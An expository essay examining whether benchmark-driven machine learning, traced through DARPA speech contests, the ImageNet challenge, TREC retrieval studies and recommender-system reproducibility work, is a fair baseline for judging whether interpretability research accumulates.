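# Benchmark-Driven Machine Learning as a Baseline for Judging Whether Interpretability Research Accumulates

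## Cumulative research and shared benchmarks

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Much of the field relies on benchmarks, which are shared datasets and tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that separate groups can compare their methods. Many benchmarks have a leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by score. Interpretability research, which tries to explain why trained models behave as they do, has few agreed measures of this kind. Some interpretability researchers think this lack has held the field back, because without a score it is hard to tell which papers moved it forward.

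That worry comes from comparing interpretability with benchmark-driven machine learning, which seems much more cumulative. Research is cumulative when later work builds on earlier results, so that the field knows or can do more over time. Whether the comparison is fair depends a good deal on what "cumulative" means.

### Scores, reuse and explanations

Someone who calls a field cumulative may mean that scores on a fixed task keep rising, that later researchers reuse earlier methods and findings, or that the field's explanations become broader or more accurate. Any one of these can happen without the others, though people tend to assume that they go together.

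In an invented example, a small harbour publishes twenty years of tide records and invites programs that predict the water level a day ahead. It scores them by their average error on a further year of unpublished records. The best entry in the first year is off by 20 centimetres, and five years later the best is off by 8. Scores have improved even though every team worked in secret and started from scratch, and the winners do not know why there are two tides a day.

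Suppose someone discovers that the pull of the moon and the sun causes the tides. This explains the two daily tides and the larger ones at new and full moon, on coasts all over the world. But in a contest to predict tide heights in a bay, the theory is off by 25 centimetres because it leaves out the bay's shape, so it comes last on the leaderboard despite being the best explanation anyone has had. A widely reused method can also be wrong. Two hundred papers might adopt the same correction for a drifting tide gauge, each citing the one before, until someone finds that the correction was never right.

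*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson's (2024) history of how AI research judges itself, describes a similar case in biology. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, effectively solved the task that structural biologists had set in a long-running contest. Koch and Peterson judge that it left the biologists no closer to understanding how a protein folds.

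### The common task framework

Machine learning's way of making scores comparable is the common task framework. In its full form it works like this:

1. An organiser picks a narrow problem and a measure of success, such as the share of words that a program transcribes correctly from recorded speech.
2. The organiser collects examples along with their known correct answers, the ground truth, and publishes part of the collection as training data.
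3. The rest stays hidden as a test set.
4. Teams build whatever they like from the training data and hand in their programs.
5. A neutral referee runs each program on the test set, computes the score automatically and publishes the ranking.

The hidden test set does most of the work. A program could memorise every training example, score perfectly on those and fail on everything else. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what a score on unseen data entitles anyone to conclude. The referee computes an average error over the n test examples,

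R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the program, xᵢ a test example, yᵢ its correct answer and ℓ the penalty for the gap between answer and prediction. This average is a good estimate of the error to expect on fresh examples if the test data played no part in building the program, if the examples are independent draws from a single source, and if there are enough of them.

The number of test items a benchmark needs depends on the size of the gain to be detected. A program that gets 90% of 1,000 items right has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a half-point lead over another program may be luck. With 100,000 items, the standard error falls to a tenth of a point.

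Even then, the estimate applies only to new examples from the same source. Concluding from "fewer errors on these recordings" that "machines are getting better at recognising speech" requires further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state and defend. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence tests. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score measures what it is named after.

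### From Pierce's letter to DARPA's contests

The framework grew out of embarrassment over untested claims in speech recognition and machine translation. In 1969 John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, wrote a letter about speech recognition to an acoustics journal. He thought the field attracted money much as "schemes for turning water into gasoline" do, and that researchers got it by deceit and glamour. He had already written a politer but equally gloomy report on machine translation. Pierce thought this work lacked "simple, clear, sure knowledge" and that researchers made large promises based on attractive theories without anyone testing them. According to Koch and Peterson, his attack largely ended funding for computational linguistics until 1986, apart from one programme in the early 1970s.

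In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a small budget for renewed speech recognition research and needed to show what it bought. He proposed a contest in which teams would compete for the highest accuracy on recordings they had never heard. The winner would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that works out the most likely words behind a stretch of sound. The statistical model won narrowly. A year later, with five more teams competing, it beat the rule-based system decisively.

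This surprised everyone involved. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and theory-minded linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The measure was crude, since counting correct words ignores meaning, idiom and which words matter. Yet in two years it settled an argument that debate had failed to settle. One speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again".

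Bill Highleyman had already outlined much of the idea in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and he mailed his dataset to other researchers. But DARPA had the money and authority to make the approach a norm. Contests spread to document retrieval and computer vision. In 1993 Bell Labs researchers released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became one of the best-known datasets in machine learning. Current methods classify about 99.87% of the digits correctly, and researchers consider the dataset solved. Conferences began to run contests without government involvement, and companies began to pay for them. Eventually a state-of-the-art score became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the major venues. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase from Moritz Hardt, call this the "iron rule" of machine learning.

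The linguist Mark Liberman has observed that, over decades of such contests, error rates fall by a roughly fixed percentage each year until they level off at a point that depends on the task and the data. He adds that most of the progress comes from many small improvements, and that researchers celebrate a gain of 1%. Small gains matter because they compound. An error rate of 30% that falls by a tenth each year reaches about 10% after a decade. The case that benchmarks drive cumulative research rests mostly on this pattern, which depends on a measure fine enough to register each small improvement.

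### What the scores replaced

Koch and Peterson studied how this affected AI as a science. They interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA and standards-institute officials who had introduced the contests, and read archives going back to the 1950s. They also analysed 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 to estimate how fast new work appeared on each of five approaches to AI.

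Koch and Peterson's central distinction is between "organic" and "formal" evaluation. In organic evaluation, researchers weigh a peer's result for accuracy, simplicity, cost and explanatory power, and over years they adopt it or let it drop. In formal evaluation, they choose one value or a few, fix a way to measure them, and get a verdict at once. AI before the late 1980s had only organic evaluation, and it worked badly. Researchers disagreed about whether to imitate the brain, the mind or formal logic, so they also disagreed about what counted as success. They demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as stacking virtual blocks, and the results rarely carried over to anything larger. Benchmarks let them stop arguing about what intelligence is and compare error rates instead. Koch and Peterson see the steady small gains that followed as what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal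 science.

They also describe a drawback, which they call a monoculture. From 2013, the number of publications on deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) rose sharply, while the number on other approaches stayed flat and so shrank as a share of a growing field. When a paper has to beat the best existing score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the method that achieved it. A later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a feedback loop in which benchmarks favoured accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the opacity of those networks made any slower kind of judgement harder. Explainability was one of the values that received less weight as a result.

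The evidence that the field narrowed to one method is stronger than the evidence that benchmarks ended the earlier stalemate. The publication counts begin in 1993, six years after the first contest, so the account of the earlier period depends on interviews and archives, including the memories of people who ran the contests. The narrowing is hard to attribute to benchmarks alone, because they coexisted with a healthy variety of methods for about 25 years. It came when large datasets and graphics chips gave one method an advantage the others couldn't match. Koch and Peterson say much the same, arguing that limited computing power, peer review and formal theory had kept the other methods in use.

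### Why contests are not enough

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) credits benchmarks with much, but not all, of machine learning's speed. He argues that three practices matured together over the preceding decade: researchers share data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on challenges with a public score. Where all three are routine, someone can read about a result, rerun it within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score improves.

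Donoho's case is clearest where one practice is missing. Researchers who share data and code without a challenge, as in much exploratory data analysis, have no defined task to draw many people to the same problem. In clinical research there may be code and a task, but few researchers can access the patient records because of privacy. Netflix offered a million-dollar prize for predicting its customers' tastes, with shared data and a public score but no general sharing of code, so rivals could see who was winning but couldn't build on the winner's work. A contest by itself can produce rising scores, but others need the code to reuse the methods. A winning entry may even be a set of arbitrary tweaks that won by chance, and Donoho warns that "Competitions don't, inevitably, produce lasting results or knowledge."

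He even says that deep learning was replaceable. He argues that if it had not triumphed in 2012, some other method would have taken the leading role, given the same practices and investment. As support, he cites earlier decades of challenges in which recognition of faces, fingerprints and speech improved a great deal without deep learning.

That argument rests on long experience, and nobody can rerun the 2010s to check it. Donoho himself stresses that computing power grew enormously over the same years. The fields that took up challenges early also tended to be those with a checkable right answer, and they might have moved fast anyway. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* is more guarded. It accepts as undeniable that benchmarks have driven progress, but calls the scientific case for them "far less clear".

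### Interpretability and the missing requirement

Developers of a neural network design the training procedure and leave the network to find its own way of doing the task. For example, one small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face used Fourier transforms, a method based on waves, instead of carrying as a person would. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and what makes it act as it does, which takes more than watching its outputs. Much current work is mechanistic, which means it looks for explanations in the network's internal workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into taking the network apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. It counts a network as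 understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal. The field therefore has a notion of success, but it is hard to turn that notion into a number that everyone accepts.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Chris Olah and colleagues launched the "Circuits" programme in 2020 with networks that process images, and others extended it to language models. One much-studied circuit handles sentences that name two people and describe one of them giving something away, which the model has to complete with the other person's name. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how closely the model's behaviour matches the original. This closeness is called the circuit's faithfulness. People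 may still have little idea how a highly faithful circuit works.

Sparse autoencoders address an earlier difficulty, that of finding the right parts to look at. Single neurons make poor units, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a few active features out of a very large number, in the hope that each feature has a readable meaning. In the basic version, training minimises

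‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fⱼ|,

where x is the original activity, x̂ the version rebuilt from the features, fⱼ the strength of each feature and λ the price of using features at all. Researchers had scaled the method to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Nothing in the formula measures whether a person can make sense of a feature. Accurate rebuilding and sparse use of features are proxy metrics: they stand in for a quality that no one can measure directly.

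Interpretability researchers have themselves criticized their field's lack of shared benchmarks. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability should be judged by what its findings let people do. They write that mainstream machine learning has a "forcing function" that interpretability lacks: "new methods must demonstrate gains on established benchmarks". Applied researchers get immediate feedback from benchmark scores, while an interpretability paper can be published for the novelty of its method alone. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) likewise notes the lack of accepted metrics for whether an interpretation is faithful, complete or useful.

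This is plausible as a description of publishing habits, and Orgad and colleagues concede that mainstream machine learning shares some of the bad incentives. The bolder claim is that machine learning is cumulative because researchers have to beat a benchmark, and that interpretability accumulates less because they don't have to. That holds only if the gains reported in benchmark-driven fields are real and add up, and if explanations can be ranked by a score.

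## Image classification: rankings that held on new data

Image classification is the strongest case for the view that benchmarks make research cumulative. The task is to name the object in a photograph, and from 2010 to 2017 much of the field's work centered on a yearly contest, the ImageNet challenge. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.25%, and entrants freely borrowed methods from earlier winners. When researchers later tested the same models on newly collected photographs, accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points, but the models that had done better on the original photographs still did better on the new ones.

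### The ImageNet challenge

ImageNet is a set of about 14 million photographs, sorted under some 22,000 nouns. Its makers searched the web for each noun and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to confirm what the pictures showed. The ImageNet challenge used 1,000 of these categories, including 120 dog breeds, and some are hard for people too. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. From 2012, teams trained their programs on 1,281,167 labelled images and could check their progress on 50,000 more. The organisers scored the programs on another 100,000 images and kept those labels secret, so the contest followed the common task framework almost exactly.

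Each image has a single label, even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program has no way to know which of the two the label names. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted an error only when all five missed. Over N test images, this top-5 error is

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ),

where Cᵢ is the label of image i, cᵢⱼ is the program's j-th guess, and d is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, and a measure that punished confusing a dog with a ship more than confusing two dogs. All three measures put the entries in the same order, so they kept the simplest.

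Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning entries' error rates through 2014. ImageNet's official results pages cover 2015 and 2016, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) covers 2017.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | Hand-designed features with a simple classifier |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | Longer summaries of hand-designed features |
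| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | Deep convolutional network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several convolutional networks, averaged |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Deeper network with filters at several scales |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | Much deeper networks with residual connections |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | Combination of several networks |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | Network that reweights its own features |

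The first two winners relied on hand-designed features, which are rules for converting patches of edge and texture into numbers. AlexNet learned its features from the raw pixels. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built it as a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across an image and stacks many layers of them. It had 60 million adjustable parameters and ran on graphics chips. They used dropout, which switches off random units during training, to stop it from memorising the training images. The runner-up still used hand-designed features and had an error of 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner.

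Most of the field switched to convolutional networks within a year. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the first three contests combined, and the vast majority used them. Oxford's VGG team came third in 2012 with hand-designed features and an error of 27.0%, then second in 2014 with a convolutional network of up to 19 layers and an error of 7.3%. The team built that network on Caffe, a free software package by Yangqing Jia, who was on the GoogLeNet team that beat it. Donoho thinks a contest needs this kind of sharing if others are to build on the winner's work.

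Interpretability also played a small part in this. Matthew Zeiler, who won in 2013 with Clarifai, chose his network designs using a technique he and Rob Fergus had developed for visualising what a network's layers respond to.

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) traces what each later design took from earlier ones. VGG kept AlexNet's general plan but used smaller filters and more layers. Very deep networks were hard to train because the training signal for early layers fades as it passes back through the later ones. ResNet addressed this by adding each block's input x to its output, so that the block computes x + F(x) and only has to learn the correction F. DenseNet extended the idea by connecting every layer to every other. MobileNet V3, a network for phones, reused SENet's squeeze-and-excitation module, and in 2022 ConvNeXt combined parts from several of its predecessors.

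So image classification was cumulative in that scores rose and people reused one another's methods. It is less certain how much of this to credit to the contest. *Academic competitions* (2023), a survey of such contests, calls ImageNet a catalyst and a solid test bed for these ideas, but says the challenge did not itself provoke them.

The winning error fell by about 30% a year on average, but the yearly drop ranged from 9% to 46%. The decline was less steady than Mark Liberman described, and the biggest drops came with new network designs. Part of the 2011 and 2012 improvement may also reflect changes in the task, because the organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011 and 90 in 2012. The early wins are unlikely to be due to chance. Russakovsky and colleagues redrew the test images at random thousands of times and recomputed each score. In 99.9% of the draws, GoogLeNet's 2014 error stayed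 between 6.40% and 6.92%, and VGG's between 7.05% and 7.60%.

### New photographs, same order

A small sampling error doesn't rule out overfitting to the test. Although the contest's test labels were secret, most papers reported accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels anyone could download. Researchers tuned their models against those images for most of a decade, so some of the progress may have been specific to them.

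Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building the test set again. They took pictures uploaded in the same period as the original images to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had drawn on. They showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 images, with instructions modelled on the original ones, and asked which images showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each image. The grids also contained some of the old validation images, so the team could match new pictures to old ones by how often workers selected them. The team ended up with 10,000 new photographs, ten per category.

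Every model did worse on them, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points. (These figures count only the first guess.) For the best model of 2018, the loss in top-5 accuracy undid about five years of progress. The drop could have three causes, which Recht and colleagues separate like this:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L_S is a model's error on the old test set, and L_D is its error on the whole population of images from which that set was drawn. L_S′ and L_D′ are the same quantities for the new set. The first bracket measures overfitting to the old images, the second measures any difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third measures random variation from drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, this random variation accounts for at most about one percentage point.

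To tell overfitting from difficulty, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. If overfitting were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest history of tuning to draw on. In fact they lost slightly less. Across all the models, accuracy on the new images followed a nearly straight line,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

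so that each point gained on the old test was worth a little more than a point on the new one. The same experiment on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images, gave a slope of 1.7. One kind of overfitting would escape this check: if years of tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the line would look no different.

For example, VGG-19 classified 74.2% of the old images correctly, and ResNet-152 classified 78.3%. On the new images, they scored 61.9% and 67.0%. ResNet's old score overestimated its accuracy on the new images by 11 points, and ResNet did worse on them than VGG had done on the old ones. But ResNet was still the better model, so choosing it based on the old scores would have been correct, and its lead grew from about four points to five.

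Rankings were less stable among models with similar accuracy. PNASNet came first on the old images with 82.9% and NASNet-A came fourth with 82.5%. On the new images both scored 72.2%, with NASNet-A ranked first and PNASNet third. The study is therefore good evidence that leads of several percentage points hold on new data, but weak evidence that leads of a few tenths of a point do. This matters for the argument that many small gains compound, because researchers can't build on small improvements unless they identify them correctly.

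### Why accuracy fell

The drop probably came from a subtle difference in which photographs the workers approved. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, using images that a larger share of workers had accepted. Compared with the original test, models scored about 2 points higher on the set with the most readily accepted images and about 12 points lower on the closely matched set. All the labels in both sets were correct, yet the choice of images changed accuracy by 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks after AlexNet.

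They also offer a toy model of how scores can fall while the order survives, though they don't present it as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ and each program a skill s. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

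When σ = 1 and μ = 0, two programs with skills of 1.4 and 1.0 get 84% and 76% of images right. If the images become harder and μ rises to 0.5, their scores fall to 74% and 64%, but the more skilled program stays ahead. The order holds because a single number captures how good each program is. A program that was much better at recognizing dogs than boats could move up or down the ranking with the mix of pictures.

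These results undercut the famous claim that computers surpassed people on ImageNet in 2015. The human error rate in that comparison, 5.1%, came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person practised on 100 images and had an error rate of 12.0%. More than a third of the first person's mistakes involved fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, and about a quarter came from not realising that the right category was on the list. ResNet beat the first person by about 1.5 percentage points, far less than the shifts in accuracy that Recht and colleagues produced by choosing different photographs. They also found that their new CIFAR-10 images were harder for the models but not for people.

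### A deliberately different benchmark

The new test sets imitated the old ones, so they leave open whether models had become better at recognising objects in general. In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues retrained ImageNet models on other image datasets. Recht and colleagues summarise the study as finding that models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on the other datasets too, and that the relationship was again roughly linear. But those datasets were old and familiar, so researchers could already have tuned their designs to them. Salaudeen and Hardt add that the order of the models did not replicate cleanly on some of the smaller datasets, despite the strong overall correlation.

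ImageNot is a harsher test. It matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories and about 1,000 examples of each, but differs in almost everything else. Its creators excluded every ImageNet category and picked images from a huge web crawl by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. No one checked the labels by hand. They trained nine well-known architectures from scratch, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt. Because they already knew which ranking would make a striking result, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every architecture the same budget.

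The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. AlexNet scored 57% on ImageNet and about 40% on ImageNot, while the best design, EfficientNet V2, scored 85% and about 60%. On both datasets, EfficientNet V2 was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that if the field had adopted ImageNot instead, it would have recognised the same designs as advances.

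That claim is about recognising good ideas once someone has had them. Retraining experiments cannot show whether researchers working on ImageNot would have come up with ResNet. The nine designs were milestones from a whole decade, chosen for their popularity. Some, such as ResNet and DenseNet, score almost the same on ImageNet, and Salaudeen and Hardt caution that chance variation in training can affect comparisons between designs that close. Both datasets consist of pictures from the web, so the result is weaker evidence about medical scans or satellite images.

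In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt draws the general lesson that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but model rankings do to a surprising degree. He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and finds their success puzzling, because researchers put test sets on the internet when statistical theory called for keeping them locked away.

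Two things may partly explain why the mistake did so little harm. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers tend to act on a test result only when it clearly beats the previous best, which limits how much they can learn about the test set's quirks. Alternatively, the networks people train may be too alike for overfitting to favour one over another. The evidence isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

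### Label errors and saturation

Wrong labels damage a ranking less than one might expect. Suppose a fifth of the labels in a test set are wrong at random. A model that is truly right 85% of the time will score about 68%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score about 64%. The order is the same, but the gap is smaller, so it takes more images to detect. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group reports a related proof that, with unreliable annotators, the best way to rank models is to collect a single label for each of many images.

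Systematic errors are worse than random ones, because a model can learn the pattern. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found only five wrong labels. But Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels. They describe a picture of a dog sitting in a street. If a program answers with two kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, all five guesses are sensible, but the top-5 rule can still mark the answer wrong.

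By 2020 this had begun to limit what ImageNet could measure. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for the validation images and allowed more than one per image. Among the weaker half of the models tested, scores on the old and new labels rose together. Among the stronger models the scores were less strongly correlated, and several models agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did. A higher score on the old labels could now mean that a model had learned the original annotators' labeling habits.

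The ImageNet contest was already saturated by 2016, meaning scores were so close to the ceiling that it could no longer separate good methods from better ones. The top three teams that year had errors of 2.991%, 3.031% and 3.042%, according to the ImageNet results. First and third place were 51 images apart out of 100,000, which is about one standard error. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

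ImageNet lasted longer than most benchmarks. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language, only about half of which had results from three or more points in time. Among the 1,079 score histories long enough to analyse, 460 showed continuous growth, as ImageNet's did, 378 rose quickly and then levelled off, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump. Using ImageNet as the model for another field therefore means choosing an unusually successful benchmark, since many others saturated quickly or never attracted enough users to support a line of work.

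One proposed remedy is a dynamic benchmark, to which people keep adding examples that the current best models get wrong. Hardt's group has proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

### Language models

The ImageNet results depended on every team training on the same images. Developers of language models train on large web crawls whose contents outsiders don't know. Hardt compares the situation to an exam in which a weaker student may have crammed better. He suggests training every model further on the same task-specific examples before the test. This makes the comparison fair again, but it requires extra training for every model on the leaderboard.

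A second difficulty comes from combining many tasks into one ranking. ImageNet had one task, and a single number for skill described its models fairly well. Language-model benchmarks often cover dozens of tasks, and the order of two models in the combined ranking can depend on which other models are included. Suppose a benchmark adds up each model's places across five tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses to it on two, so A leads with 1+1+1+2+2 = 7 to B's 2+2+2+1+1 = 8. Then a weaker model, C, is added, which comes last on the first three tasks but places between B and A on the other two. A's total rises to 9 while B's stays at 8, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

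Adding up raw scores would avoid this reversal, but tasks with widely spread scores would then outweigh the rest. Hardt treats this as a version of a problem from social choice theory, where every way of combining voters' rankings has flaws. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the overall order becomes to irrelevant changes. He reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top models, so these benchmarks lack the stability of the ImageNet rankings.

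The last difficulty is finding people qualified to grade the answers. ImageNet had a mild form of this problem when models became more accurate than the original labels, and paying people to re-examine the photographs fixed it. For tasks where models outperform their human evaluators, developers have started using other models as judges, but those judges favour their own output. Statistical corrections combine the judge's verdicts with a small number of human labels. But Hardt writes that when the new model is at least as good as its judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels.

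## Document retrieval and recommendation: reported gains that did not add up

Document retrieval, the task behind search engines, means ranking a collection of documents by their relevance to a query. The field has had shared test sets and standard scores since the early 1990s, but these weren't enough to make its research cumulative. For at least a decade, its many small gains mostly didn't add up the way ImageNet's did. Researchers kept publishing statistically significant improvements, but few of the improved systems beat the best ones from years before.

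### A decade of papers

The test sets came from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which runs yearly contests. Organisers supply documents and queries, teams submit rankings, and human assessors judge which documents are relevant. Afterwards anyone can reuse the documents, queries and judgments. The usual score for one query is average precision,

AP = (1/R) Σ P(k),

where R is the number of relevant documents, P(k) is the share of the first k results that are relevant, and the sum runs over the ranks k that hold a relevant document. If a query has two relevant documents and a system puts them first and fourth, it scores (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Researchers average this over all the queries.

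Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, checked whether these scores had risen. They went through the papers from two leading conferences, one from 1998 to 2008 and the other from 2004 to 2008. From each paper that tested on TREC collections, they recorded the baseline score and the score with the new technique. They then plotted the pairs by year, next to the scores of the original contest entries.

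The plots had no upward trend. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop version of the study, counts 108 papers, only three of which reported a score on the standard search task above that of the best automatic entry in the original contest. Later researchers could consult the relevance judgments, which the original entrants had not seen. Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, scored 0.248 on one popular collection, which beat all but four of the results published on that collection since its release. However, scores kept rising on one web-search task from 2003.

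### How every paper can win

Papers can report significant gains while the best score does not rise. In an invented example, a contest ends with a best score of 0.30. Over the next eight years, four groups publish improvements on the same collection, each over a baseline it picked itself.

| Paper | Baseline | With new technique | Gain | Best contest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 15% | 0.30 |
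| Year 4 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 14% | 0.30 |
| Year 6 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 16% | 0.30 |
| Year 8 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 14% | 0.30 |

All four gains can be real and statistically significant even if both systems in each comparison are poor, because a significance test only checks whether the gap between them is bigger than luck would produce. The best score is still 0.30, although someone who read only the abstracts might multiply the four gains and think search had improved by 73%. Nobody has tried the new techniques on the system that scored 0.30.

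Four techniques that each improve a poor system might not improve the contest winner. Suppose all four work by finding relevant documents that use different words from the query. A poor system misses many of those documents, so any of the four techniques improves it, but the contest winner may already find most of them.

Armstrong's group tested whether gains add up by switching common techniques on and off in a single search engine. The gains added up on average, but how much one technique helped depended on which others were running. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) tried newer techniques on a wider range of systems. In one experiment, they applied six methods for making search results more varied to 71 systems from TREC contests. A significant gain over one weak system, or even several, was a poor guide to the effect on a strong one,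 and some strong systems got worse.

Kharazmi and colleagues also correct the best-known conclusion of the 2009 study, that there was "no evidence that ad-hoc retrieval technology has improved". Many papers had used queries of a few words, while the contest record they failed to beat often came from a system that used a full description of what the user wanted. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared short-query results only with each other, published results beat the contest record more than once on every collection they replotted, and on two collections most published results did. Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion was therefore too strong. The correction does not affect their finding that researchers often chose weak baselines.

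### Lin's criticism of neural retrieval

Nine years later Jimmy Lin, a retrieval researcher at the University of Waterloo, complained in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018) that little had changed. He compared the results of two new papers on neural networks for search with those of an old method that he had tuned carefully. The old method ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words, then adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. It scored 0.2973 against 0.2971 for the best network in the first paper, and 0.2991 against 0.272 in the second.

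Lin acknowledged that two papers prove little about a field. A follow-up he co-wrote, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), therefore collected 109 papers that had used the same collection, from a 2004 TREC contest. Only six reported a score above the contest's best, 0.333. The highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009. A third of the papers used a baseline worse than the median contest entry. Some papers were about speed or theory and didn't aim for a record, but that doesn't explain why so many used such weak baselines.

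Yang and colleagues then added five neural models to the tuned old method. Four brought no significant gain, but the fifth raised the score from 0.3033 to 0.3152, so at least one neural model improved on a strong baseline.

Lin blames incentives more than dishonesty. Tuning a baseline takes work and shrinks the improvement a researcher can report, so researchers who do it properly publish less than their rivals. He contrasts retrieval with natural language processing, where researchers usually copy the results table from the previous best paper and add a row, which creates an informal leaderboard. Armstrong's group had built a public website for comparing retrieval results, but few researchers used it.

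### Recommendation

Recommender systems predict which films, products or articles someone will choose, based on past choices. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found 18 papers proposing deep learning methods for this task at four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018. They counted only seven as reproducible, meaning that they could obtain working code and at least one of the original datasets with its split into training and test data.

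They reran those seven next to simple methods, some of them decades old. One simple method recommends items similar to those a user already chose, and measures the similarity of items i and j as

sᵢⱼ = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h),

where rᵢ records which users chose item i, and h is a number that the researcher sets. Suppose one person has watched two obscure films that nobody else has seen. With h = 0, their similarity is 1, the maximum. Two popular films with 100 viewers each, 80 of them shared, get only 0.8. Setting h to 10 cuts the obscure pair to 0.09 and the popular pair to 0.73, which makes far more sense. A researcher who leaves h at zero has a much weaker baseline, and one of the seven papers had done exactly that.

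After tuning, the simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put a correct item in the top five 54% of the time, against 42% for the neural method. Another neural method had won by a wide margin on the data split its developers published, but the test set in that split didn't look like a random sample. On a random split, the method did no better than recommending popular items. The seventh method beat the simple ones by 10 to 20%, but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011.

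Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned their own baselines but took the neural methods' settings from the original papers, which is reasonably fair because the inventors had picked those settings for the same data. In an extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural methods they could reproduce.

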